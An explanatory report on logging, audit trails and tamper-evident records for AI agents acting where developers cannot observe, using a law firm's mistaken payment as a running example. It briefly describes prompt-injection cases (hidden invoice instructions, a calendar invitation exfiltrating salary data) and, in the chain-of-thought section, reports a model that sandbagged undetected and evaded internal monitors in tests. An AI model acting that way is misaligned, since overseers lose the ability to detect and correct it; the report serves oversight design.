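# Oversight and logging of AI agents in channels their developers cannot observe

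## What developers cannot see, and who can

Oversight of AI agents means finding out what an autonomous AI system is doing or has done, stopping it where necessary, and holding someone responsible for the result. Most of the evidence comes from logs, which are records that software writes automatically as events happen. With a chatbot, the company that made the model could usually supply that evidence because the whole exchange ran through its servers. Agents, however, send messages, move money and change files on other people's systems, often where the model's maker keeps no record or has no access. They also act more than they used to. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

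### The parties and their records

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the agent runtime, runs in a loop with tools so that it can act as well as answer. The runtime sends the model an instruction and the material the task needs. The model returns text, which may name a tool and the values to give it, such as a payment tool with an invoice number, an amount and an account. The runtime carries out the call and includes the result in its next message to the model. The loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. The parties around an agent see very different things because the model acts only through the runtime.

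Suppose a law firm uses an agent to pay translators, expert witnesses and a company that sorts documents for trials. The agent reads confidential client files to check that each invoice matches the work done. It exchanges messages with the document company's agent to negotiate prices, and sends payment orders to the firm's bank. The firm hosts the agent's runtime on its own machines and buys access to the model under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the seller keeps no prompts or responses after answering a request.

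The company that trained the model is the developer. The law firm is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes or for its users. The supplier, the supplier's agent and the bank are counterparties, the outside people, services or agents that the firm's agent acts on. Often a cloud host also rents out the computers that run the model or the runtime.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record generated by using an AI system, including prompts, model responses, replies from tools, and metadata such as timestamps. An audit trail is a set of linked logs from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. Recorded tool calls do not make an audit trail if nothing connects a payment to the partner who authorised it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "auditability" for the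 system property that makes this reconstruction possible, and argue that no agent system can be accountable without it.

An access right is a rule that sets who may open a record, on what grounds, how much of it they may see, and whose approval they need. An observer is a person or system that is independent of the party being watched and has a right to see the work as it happens. An observer with the power to intervene could hold back a payment that someone reading the log a week later could only explain.

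### Why the developer cannot see

An unobservable channel is any route by which an agent acts or communicates whose content the developer does not see. Some channels are unobservable by default. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary case, in which the vendor of a hosted model receives each model call and ties it to an account, but does not observe the agent's outward actions, its tools, or anything the operator does to a text before sending it. So even if the law firm's developer kept every call, it could read the model's request for a payment, and the bank's reply if the runtime passed it back, but could not check either against the bank's ledger.

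A zero data retention (ZDR) contract can further limit what a developer sees. Under ZDR, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses at rest after it returns the answer, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) contains much the same promise. The developer's servers still process every prompt, and automated classifiers can examine it during processing. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even under ZDR. The developer mostly loses the ability to review prompts and responses later. How much it loses varies by company and model, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for two of its models with OpenAI's attempt to do without one.

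Technology can shut the developer out more thoroughly. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs, prompts or responses. AWS's own staff may also lack access. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design, with exceptions for certain models. Customers can choose a mode in which AWS writes no requests or responses to durable storage, although some models require a mode that permits sharing with their developers. Encryption has a similar effect when only the customer holds the keys. If a customer downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware, the developer receives no calls at all.

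Secrecy law is a separate reason that developers cannot see some channels, even where the equipment looks the same. The law restricts who may receive content from a classified government network, and a contract between the agency and the developer cannot waive that restriction. A law firm might send a disputed transcript to the developer with its clients' consent, but an official who did the same with classified material could be committing a crime.

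The remaining kind of channel arises inside an environment that the developer, rather than a customer, runs, such as a test or a training run. An agent there may open a route that nobody planned, such as a file through which it passes notes to other agents or a call that starts another copy of itself. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that methods were lacking for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent. The developer may well hold the traces on its own disks, but nobody is looking at them. Chocron and colleagues recount that while Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reconstructing the 2026 intrusion into its systems, OpenAI separately found anomalies in the evaluation that had produced the attack.

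In the table, a party "sees" whatever passes through its systems in readable form, whether or not it chooses to keep a record.

| Why the developer cannot see | Developer | Deployer | Cloud host | Counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (ZDR) | Model calls during processing; afterwards classifier results or alerts, and in some cases flagged content | Prompts, files read, tool calls and results | Computing use and network traffic, if the deployer rents machines for the runtime | Messages, requests and payments that reach it |
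| Technology: a cloud host serves the model | Nothing by default; some models require data sharing | The same as under ZDR | Model calls during processing; stored content only in some modes, with limits on staff access | The same as under ZDR |
| Technology: downloaded model on the customer's hardware | Nothing | Everything, including the model's own computation | Nothing, or computing use if the hardware is rented | The same as under ZDR |
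| Secrecy law (classified network) | Nothing, unless the agency admits cleared staff | Everything, within the agency's own access rules | What its cleared staff may see | Whatever reaches it, inside or outside the network |
| Channel that the agent opens itself | Traces on its own machines, if someone looks | Usually the developer itself | Computing use and network traffic | The intrusion, message or request, without its origin |

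A channel that the developer cannot observe is rarely hidden from everyone. The deployer can nearly always see what its agent does, and a counterparty sees whatever reaches it. But a deployer who is careless, or who is using the agent for fraud, may keep no records. Some harmful work also never reaches a counterparty. If the law firm's agent misreads a client file and puts the error into an internal memo, no outsider has evidence of it. Visibility is near its lowest when a downloaded model runs on private hardware, sends nothing out, and works for someone who keeps no log.

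The more common problem is that several parties each see part of what happened, but no one can combine the parts. A victim of an agent sees the messages or network traffic but not the account behind them, while the vendor sees the account but has no efficient way to find the right session. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive text where the agent will read it, then having the vendor search a narrow time window of its logs for that text. Their method assumes that the vendor keeps these logs and that the agent uses a hosted model. Under strict ZDR, the vendor would normally have no logs to search, so the search would have to use the law firm's own log.

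ZDR also protects only the firm's own account. Every message the firm's agent sends in a negotiation becomes an input to the supplier's agent, and so to whatever model the supplier rents. If the supplier buys from OpenAI on standard terms, OpenAI may keep those messages in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

"Visibility into AI Agents" (Chan et al., January 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It proposes collecting this information through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Most later work on these gaps builds on this three-part scheme.

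An agent identifier lets others know that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Its designer has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. Chan's own summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, gives the example of a bank that receives a unique ID with each transaction. The ID can come with other information, such as the agent's permissions or the person it acts for. A counterparty could also refuse to deal with an agent that lacks an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses this possibility and notes that thieves can steal IDs.

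Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what breaks a rule. It requires no stored log, so it is compatible with ZDR. Chan and colleagues noted that some cloud providers were already selling access without logging on condition that automated abuse monitoring stayed on. However, the software has to detect a problem immediately. It can easily hold every payment above £50,000 until a partner approves, but it would have much more difficulty judging whether the agent conceded too much in a negotiation.

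Activity logs record some of the agent's inputs and outputs so that, if nobody recognises a harm in time, an investigator can trace it to its source later. More detailed logs help the investigator more, but they require more storage and expertise and put more private information at risk. The privacy risk is severe for the law firm, because a complete log of an agent that reads client files is in effect a second copy of those files.

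Chan and colleagues used "deployer" to mean a company that serves agents or models to users, and they noted that the deployers they had in mind were also developers. Such a company could see every input and output, so it was the natural place for all three measures. The assumption that the deployer is also the developer matters a good deal for unobservable channels. The law firm deploys an agent that another company developed, so duties meant for a specialised AI company now fall largely on lawyers, who know less about the technology and may not like what the log shows. For agents that run without a deployer, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on cloud hosts, which could notice very large deployments, and on tool providers, which could demand an identifier before serving an agent.

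Adoption since then has been patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using data to the end of 2025. Only seven had published, stable identifying strings and network addresses, one (ChatGPT Agent) signed its web requests cryptographically, and ten provided detailed traces of their actions. For 21, the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Common standards are even less developed. The US standards institute NIST (2026) issued a concept paper on identifying, authorising and auditing agents in February, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew over 600 formal responses.

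### After a wrong payment

Suppose the law firm's agent pays the document company £84,000, but the partners believe the agreed price was £48,000. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of such incidents into system factors (how people built and configured the agent), contextual factors (what it met while working) and cognitive errors (what it misread or decided badly). Any of these could have contributed here. Someone may have set the payment limit too high, the invoice may have contained hidden instructions to pay more, the supplier's agent may have argued the price up, or the model may have swapped two digits. The bank statement would look the same in each case, and the developer has probably kept no prompts or responses.

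Someone at the firm would then want to know:

- Which agent sent the payment order, and which person gave it the authority to pay?
- What limits applied at that moment, and which version of the model, the instructions and the tools was in use?
- What had the agent read before it paid, and did any of it contain instructions from an outsider?
- What did the two agents agree, and do both sides' records of the negotiation match?
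- Did the runtime carry out exactly what the model requested?
- Could a person or an automatic rule have stopped the payment before the money left, and if so, why did that not happen?
- Has anyone altered or deleted part of the record since?
- Who may read the record, given that it contains clients' secrets?
- Can the firm recover the money, and where can the supplier or a client dispute the firm's account of events?

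The firm can answer most of these questions from its own systems if it chose beforehand to record the right things. The negotiation is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. Two companies whose agents only write to each other may not share such a layer, in which case each keeps its own version of the audit trail.

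Buyers of agent software will also find the least published guidance on stopping the payment, checking it independently and putting it right. For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents on agent systems, mostly research papers, which they had chosen for their technical detail. Of these, 40 clearly described how the system handles tool calls and 37 clearly described monitoring traces. Six made clear where a checkpoint sits, four whether the validator is independent of the agent, two how to recover from a wrong action, and one how an affected person could challenge it. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such controls are in practice, and the law firm would have to ask its suppliers directly.

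## Choosing where to record and what to write down

The law firm's £84,000 payment went through five places where software could have recorded it: the interface to the model, the agent runtime, the tool gateway (a checkpoint outside the agent through which all its tool calls must pass), the operating system and network, and the bank's own system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares similar positions as places to block an action. It finds that a checkpoint closer to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a rule than one closer to the bank account. Much of this also applies to logging, because software can only record what passes through it.

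### Five recording points

The model interface is the connection over which the runtime sends a prompt and receives the model's answer. A log here contains the exact text the model received, the model version, and the tool call the model output. It is the only direct evidence of whether the model itself wrote "£84,000", but it doesn't show whether the runtime made the call or what the bank did with it. The developer or cloud host controls one end of the connection and the firm controls the other, and each can keep a copy. A zero data retention contract removes the developer's copy, but the firm can still keep its own.

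The agent runtime has the most context, since it assembles every prompt, starts sub-agents, handles retries and asks people for approval. Its log can tie the payment to the task that a partner set. The firm controls the runtime, although often through another company's framework, with a log format that few other products share. The log omits whatever happens outside the runtime. If the agent writes and runs a script, the log may contain the command that started the script but none of the messages the script sent. An agent that can write files on the same machine may also be able to edit the log.

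A tool gateway records the final parameters of each call, the rule it applied and the reply. The firm normally controls the gateway or rents it from a supplier. Its log is complete only if the agent has no other way to reach the tool. If the bank password is also stored in a file on the agent's machine, a script can make a payment without using the gateway, so the password should be stored only in the gateway. The gateway also lacks the reason for a call. It can check that a payment order is well formed and below the limit, but it can't compare the £84,000 with the agreed price unless the runtime supplies that price.

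Logs from the operating system and network list the files a program opened, the processes it started and the connections it made. They cover actions taken by scripts, and they are often the only trace on the firm's side of a route the agent opened for itself. They reveal very little about what those actions meant. For example, an encrypted connection to the bank at 10:42 looks the same whether it carried an order for £48,000 or £84,000. The firm controls these logs on its own machines but shares control with the cloud host on rented ones.

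The counterparty's system holds the best evidence of the outcome. A bank's ledger, for example, shows how much money moved, and the firm's agent cannot edit it. But the bank usually has a record only of which customer's credential signed the order, not which agent used it or which partner gave the instruction. The bank also decides what to hand over, which may be only a statement. No counterparty has a record of work that stays inside the firm.

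Surapani and colleagues use an invented case to show how much a filter's position matters. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. A filter beside the model receives the proposed email but no label connecting it to the invitation. A filter at the mail gateway receives a valid credential and an outside recipient, just as it could with a legitimate email. A filter in the runtime can connect the email to the invitation if the runtime tracks where each piece of text came from. Only the mail service can catch an email that bypassed every other check. An investigator has more time than a filter and can read the invitation in a stored prompt, but couldn't tell the email from a legitimate one using only the gateway's log.

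If the law firm could keep only one log, it should probably be the gateway's, because that log sits outside the agent and records each call as the bank received it. It is far more useful when the runtime adds a task number to each call, which takes almost no effort. Agents that can run code also need operating system and network logs.

### One complete record

Nian and colleagues set five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

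- **Action recoverability:** the auditor can establish what the agent did.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log includes the context, such as retries, refusals and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** the log contains enough to decide whether the action broke a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** the auditor can trace the action back to whoever was behind it.
- **Evidence integrity:** nobody could have changed the log without detection.

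Action recoverability is measured in two ways, because a log can list every action and still omit the details an auditor needs. The first measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. The second is the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each of those actions, averaged across them. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments and an auditor needs eight fields for each. A log that lists all 100 payments but keeps only two of those fields, the time and the tool name, scores 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

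They also prove that if every entry in a log omits a field that a machine-checkable rule depends on, compliance with that rule is undecidable from the log. For example, checking a rule that a partner must approve any payment above £50,000 in advance requires the amount, the approver, and the times of the approval and the payment. If the log has no field for the approver, nobody can check the rule for any payment, however many entries the log contains. The firm cannot fix this afterwards, so it has to write down its rules before it designs the log.

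Eight fields cover most of what the partners would want to know about the wrong payment. A record of it, as the gateway might write it, could look like this (all details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Payments agent, run 31, with the versions of its model, instructions and tool list |
| Human authoriser | J. Marsh, partner; standing instruction of 1 September to pay document-review invoices on case 2291, valid until 30 September |
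| Tool and parameters | Bank payment order; £84,000.00; document company, account ending 4471; reference "invoice 3306" |
| Data touched | Invoice 3306 and messages 1–23 of the price negotiation (both from outside the firm); delivery note (internal); a fingerprint of each |
| Policy decision | Allowed under payment rule 7, version 3: approved suppliers, up to £100,000, no partner approval needed |
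| Outcome | Bank accepted the order and returned reference 88-20417 |
| Time | Request 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC; bank's reply 10:42:09 |
| Link to parent task | Record 0412, in task 2291-17, "settle September invoices"; follows record 0411, a sub-agent's check of the invoice |

The policy entry shows why nobody stopped the payment. The partners believed that any payment above £50,000 would wait for their approval, but the limit in force was £100,000. The record has to contain the version of the rule that applied at the time, because someone may have corrected the rule before an investigator looks.

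An investigator can also use the record to narrow down the cause. If invoice 3306 is for £48,000, something changed the figure between reading and paying, and the log at the model interface would show whether the model or the runtime did it. If the invoice is for £84,000 but the two agents had settled on £48,000 in the negotiation, the problem lies with the invoice.

The "data touched" field contains fingerprints instead of copies. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file. As long as the firm still has the original file, it can use the fingerprint to prove later which version of the invoice the agent read, without putting any of the text in the log. Surapani and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive inputs, which is why the account number above shows only four digits.

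Refused and abandoned attempts need records too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email, and gets a person's approval on the second try. A log of completed actions would contain only the approved email, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent had complied from the start or had found a way around a rule.

It is also safer to write the record in two steps, with the request logged before the call goes out and the outcome logged when the reply arrives. If the machine crashes in between while making a payment, the log shows a request with no outcome, and someone knows to check with the bank. A log written only after success would contain nothing, as if the payment had never happened. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage has this problem, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end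 of each phase.

### Linking records across agents

In the sample record, the payments agent had handed the invoice check to a sub-agent. Each record carries a task number, which stays the same for the whole job, and the number of the record that led to it. An auditor can follow these numbers from the payment back through the invoice check to the partner's instruction. The runtime has to pass both numbers to every sub-agent it starts, and every sub-agent has to pass them on to its tools. If any component drops them, an auditor can't use them to link later records to earlier ones.

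Breaks seem to be common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They also examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a hosted platform for building agents. Amazon's permission system checks every call and can attribute it to a service role (an account for software), but it doesn't identify the human the agent is acting for. If the law firm built its payments agent there, the firm would have to add J. Marsh's name to the record.

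Some protocols make the chain harder to fake by having each agent sign its own link. Surapani and colleagues describe one called Human Delegation Provenance. It records a person's authorisation at the start of a session, each agent then adds a signed entry, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the result offline. A signature proves that the holder of a key passed on some authority, but not that the person intended what followed. J. Marsh approved "settle September invoices", and signatures on that instruction would not show that Marsh approved paying £84,000.

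The 2026 Singapore Consensus, in its companion report on managing agents, divides the work of keeping an audit trail. Developers should provide logging that captures the agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Deployers should configure that logging for their own use and protect the log. A firm that runs its own sub-agents also operates the orchestration layer, so it is responsible for keeping their trail coherent. The document is an agreement among researchers, companies and public bodies about good practice, so it creates no legal duty, but a customer could copy the division into a contract.

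The price negotiation has no shared orchestration layer, so under the Consensus nobody is responsible for linking the two companies' records. Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation of a workflow across organisations in the literature they reviewed, and in their illustrative workflow nothing connected the two companies' logs. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format that would list the model called, the tools invoked and the data accessed.

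The firm and its supplier can manage with less. Their contract could require that the first message of every negotiation include a reference number, and that both sides log that number with a fingerprint of each message they send or receive. Anyone comparing the logs after a dispute could at least establish which messages both sides had. The companies would not have to show each other anything else about how their agents work.

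### The delay from recording before the action

Recording and checking a call before it runs makes the agent wait. Nian and colleagues measured this delay in their own program, Aegis, which sits between the model's request and the tool. Aegis extracts the text in a call's parameters, scans it for signs of risk, applies the customer's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also produces signed records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to answer, so nobody would notice the added delay.

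They list text extraction, a network round trip, classification and the policy check as parts of this delay, but not writing the record to disk, so a firm that requires a safely stored record before any money moves should measure its own system. The checks are also fairly simple. Surapani and colleagues expect that judging a call against the scope of the task, the chain of authority and the origin of its parameters could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They estimate that long sessions include dozens to hundreds of tool calls. At 200 milliseconds per call, checking 300 calls would add a minute.

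Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks. It stopped all 48 attacks the researchers selected, but also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). That error rate might matter more to a customer than the delay. If it held in ordinary use, a session of 100 calls would have about one unnecessary stop on average, and staff who see that many false alarms soon approve things without reading them. The records were weakest on responsibility, because they identified the agent that made the call and its session but not the full chain back to a person.

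The same paper also reports a code scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. The researchers reasonably infer that such projects would also produce poor audit trails, but this evidence is indirect because the findings are about security.

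They also tested whether an auditor could work without logs. Their method plants a statistical pattern in each agent's text to identify which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. When they removed every agent's identifier, the figure fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with about 4% at best for the other methods they tested. The method is a poor substitute for a log because it identifies authors but cannot check whether agents followed a rule or repair an altered record.

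The researchers acknowledge that all of this evidence comes from tools they built themselves. They did not test any commercial product or audit any one system from start to finish. The delay is the figure that matters most to a buyer and the easiest to check independently.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The Singapore Consensus includes this reasoning in what an agent's log should capture, along with the plans the agent rejected and the influence of the material it read. The payment record shows that the agent sent £84,000, while the reasoning might contain a line such as "the revised invoice includes the second batch of documents". An investigator who reads that line would know to look for a revised invoice and a second batch, and might save a day.

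The reasoning is much weaker as evidence of motive. The log proves that the model produced the sentence before the payment, but not that the sentence describes what led to the payment. Studies at Anthropic have found that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. If there is no revised invoice, the investigator knows that the reasoning was wrong, but still doesn't know why the agent paid. So reasoning is useful as a source of leads to check against the files and tool calls, but it isn't enough on its own to clear or blame an agent.

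It is also unclear how long chain-of-thought monitoring will stay useful. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

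These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and considers it better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. The law firm's most likely problem is an honest mistake, and the reasoning behind one is probably as informative as it ever was. An agent's reasoning is least reliable when the agent has something to conceal, which is when an investigator would most want it. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning but concludes that auditors also need techniques beyond reading it.

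The trend may continue because of how models are designed. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work before writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning steps become completely opaque. A firm setting up logging now should therefore make sure its audit trail still works when the reasoning field is empty. The law firm also has a good reason to keep the reasoning for weeks rather than years, since it may discuss client secrets that the agent never used in any action.

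### What full logging costs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue against logging everything, using the example of a hypothetical bank whose agents take on new clients, verifying identities and pulling credit histories. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, they argue, the cost of storing and processing the logs becomes impractical. They give no figures for storage, so an estimate would be useful.

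Assume that the law firm's agents carry out 200 tasks a day on 250 days a year, with 100 tool calls in each task, for a total of five million calls a year. Assume also that an action record like the one above takes up 2 kilobytes, and that each step adds 1,000 tokens of new text, counting the tool's reply and whatever the model writes. A token is a fragment of a word, about four characters long, so each step adds about 4 kilobytes of text. The runtime resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. On the hundredth call it sends 100,000 tokens, and the average over the task is about 50,000 tokens per call, or 200 kilobytes. The bank in the table has 1,000 times as many tasks.

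| What the organisation keeps | Per tool call | Law firm, per year | Bank, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action records only | 2 kB | 10 GB | 10 TB |
| Action records, and each new piece of text once | 6 kB | 30 GB | 30 TB |
| Action records, and the full text of every model call | about 200 kB | 1 TB | 1,000 TB |

The last assumption is that plain storage costs £0.02 per gigabyte per month and that indexing a gigabyte to make it searchable costs a one-off £2. Real prices vary a lot. At these prices, a year of the fullest log would cost the law firm £2,000 to index and £20 a month to keep. The bank would pay £2 million to index its log and £20,000 a month to keep it, or £20,000 and £200 a month if it kept only action records.

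So on storage alone, the objection is partly right for the bank and has almost no merit for the law firm. Even the bank's volume is mostly repeated text, and keeping each piece once, with a note of which calls included it, cuts the total by about 97%. The estimate leaves out the engineers who run the system. It also leaves out copies of documents and screenshots, which can easily take up more space than the text. An agent that works in a web browser and saves a 500-kilobyte image after every call would add 2.5 terabytes a year at the law firm.

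Processing costs are harder to reduce, because if another model has to read everything the agents do, the cost grows with every token. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share it flags. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend the same approach to monitoring in general, with most of the effort on the agents that can do the most damage. They also advise against capturing every reasoning step and tool call. That seems right for reasoning steps but, given the estimate, not for tool calls, because a complete set of action records is the cheapest part of the log and the part an investigator needs most.

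The comparison with network security needs care because network engineers look for patterns across millions of packets, so they can often log just one in 1,000. A firm that sampled at that rate while looking for one wrong payment would have a 99.9% chance of having no record of it. Sampling makes sense for content, where the aim is to find habits and recurring errors, but not for actions.

With a tiered log, the law firm could keep every action record for as long as it keeps its accounts, and the surrounding text for 30 days. People often notice a wrong payment only when the monthly statement arrives, so the text should still be there when they do. After 30 days the firm would delete the text, except for payments above a set amount, calls that a rule refused or a person had to approve, anything under investigation, and a random 2% of the remaining tasks. At 200 tasks a day, the random sample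 comes to about four, few enough for someone to read. It would almost certainly miss a mistake that happened once, but a mistake that recurred in 100 tasks would have an 87% chance of appearing in it. The client secrets in the text may be a better reason to shorten the 30 days than storage costs.

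## Protecting the log against changes and gaps

An ordinary log is a file or a database table, so anyone with the right password can replace "no partner approval needed" with "approved by J. Marsh", and nobody reading it later could tell. The record of the £84,000 payment would embarrass whoever set the limit at £100,000, and that person may also administer the log. An intruder who takes over the agent has a similar reason to edit it. Surapani and colleagues report that NIST wants logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 involved falsified transcripts.

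A log is tamper-evident if someone can detect later changes, deletions or gaps in it, even if nothing prevents them. Nian and colleagues found this protection in only two of the agent auditing approaches they surveyed, although the techniques are decades old and add very little overhead.

### A chain of hashes

The fingerprints in the payment record are cryptographic hashes. A hash has a fixed length however long the file is, which for the widely used SHA-256 is 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash or to recover an unknown input from its hash.

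Hashing each record separately wouldn't help much, because whoever edits a record can hash the new version and overwrite the old code. A hash chain therefore feeds each hash into the next one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on all earlier records.

As a simplified example of the check, suppose a log contains three payments and H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount in pounds, and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. The starting hash is 0.

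| Record | Amount | Number to divide by 997 | Stored hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, translator | £1,200 | 31 × 0 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 203 |
| 2, document company | £84,000 | 31 × 203 + 84,000 = 90,293 | 563 |
| 3, expert witness | £650 | 31 × 563 + 650 = 18,103 | 157 |

Someone now changes the middle payment to £48,000. An auditor who recalculates the chain still gets 203 for the first record, but gets 455 for the second, where the log has 563, so the check fails at record 2. A more careful editor would also replace 563 with 455. Record 2 then passes, but the third hash comes out as 797 instead of 157, and the check fails at record 3. If the editor replaces that hash too, the whole chain passes, and the auditor can detect the change only if someone other than the editor kept a copy of the original hash, 157.

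The toy rule is much too weak for real use because an editor could find in seconds another payment, such as £84,997, that also gives 563. SHA-256 rules out such substitutes, but it doesn't stop an editor from recalculating every hash from the altered record to the end. The last record in a chain is especially easy to change because no later hash depends on it.

### Keys that change with every record

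In 1997 the cryptographers Bellare and Yee worked out how to stop an intruder from recalculating earlier entries, a property they called forward integrity. The recorder and a verifier on another machine start with the same secret key. The recorder uses the key to compute a code for the first record, and nobody could produce that code without the key. It then hashes the key to make the next key, erases the old one, and uses the new key for the second record.

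An intruder who breaks in at record 500 finds only the key for record 500. Hashing it gives the key for record 501, but nobody can run the hash backwards to get the key for record 499. The intruder therefore can't produce a valid code for an altered record 412, while the verifier, who still has the first key, can recalculate every code. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also makes the earlier entries unreadable to the intruder. That would help a law firm whose log mentions client matters.

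The intruder can write anything from record 500 onwards. The intruder can also delete the last few records and stop the recorder, which leaves a valid but shorter log. A verifier who doesn't know how many records to expect could mistake this for a period without activity. If the recorder writes an entry every minute even when nothing happens, the verifier has reason to suspect tampering when the entries stop.

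Forward integrity also assumes that the organisation keeping the log was honest until the break-in. Crosby and Wallach (2009) reject this premise in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* and assume that the logger may be dishonest from the start. Their assumption fits the law firm better. If the firm runs the recorder and holds the first key, it can generate every later key and rewrite the whole log.

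### Proving one record among a million

To check a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every link between two known hashes, which is a lot of work if the dispute concerns one payment. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The recorder hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root.

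Suppose a tree contains 1,048,576 records. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so one hash remains after 20 rounds. To prove that the £84,000 payment is in the tree, the firm gives the auditor the payment record and the 20 hashes needed to recompute the root, one from each round. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the combination, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result matches a root that the auditor already had, the record was in the tree when the firm produced that root.

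With SHA-256, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A proof needs one hash for each level below the root, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains, so doubling the log adds only one hash. The law firm's five million tool calls a year would need 23 hashes, and the five billion at the bank in the earlier cost estimate would need 33.

The auditor doesn't see any other record, but the first of the 20 hashes is that of a neighbouring record. If that record is short and predictable, the auditor could guess its contents and test each guess against the hash. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

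Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving an event is in a log of 80 million events could require an 800-megabyte trace with a hash chain, while their tree did it with 3 kilobytes. Their prototype processed 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware produced the signatures. At the slower rate, it would process a year of the law firm's tool calls in about 48 minutes.

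Their version of the tree also lets a logger prove that records have only been added to a log. Suppose an auditor has one root from when the log contained three records and a later root from when it contained seven. The logger sends a few hashes from which the auditor can calculate both roots, the older one by treating everything after the third record as empty. If both results match the roots the auditor already has, the first three records haven't changed.

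The tree can also handle agreed deletions. Crosby and Wallach label the records and carry the labels up the tree, so that a logger can delete old events and still prove that it deleted none it had to keep. The law firm could use this to show that it kept the record of every payment above a set amount when it deleted the rest.

### Leaving a hash with a witness

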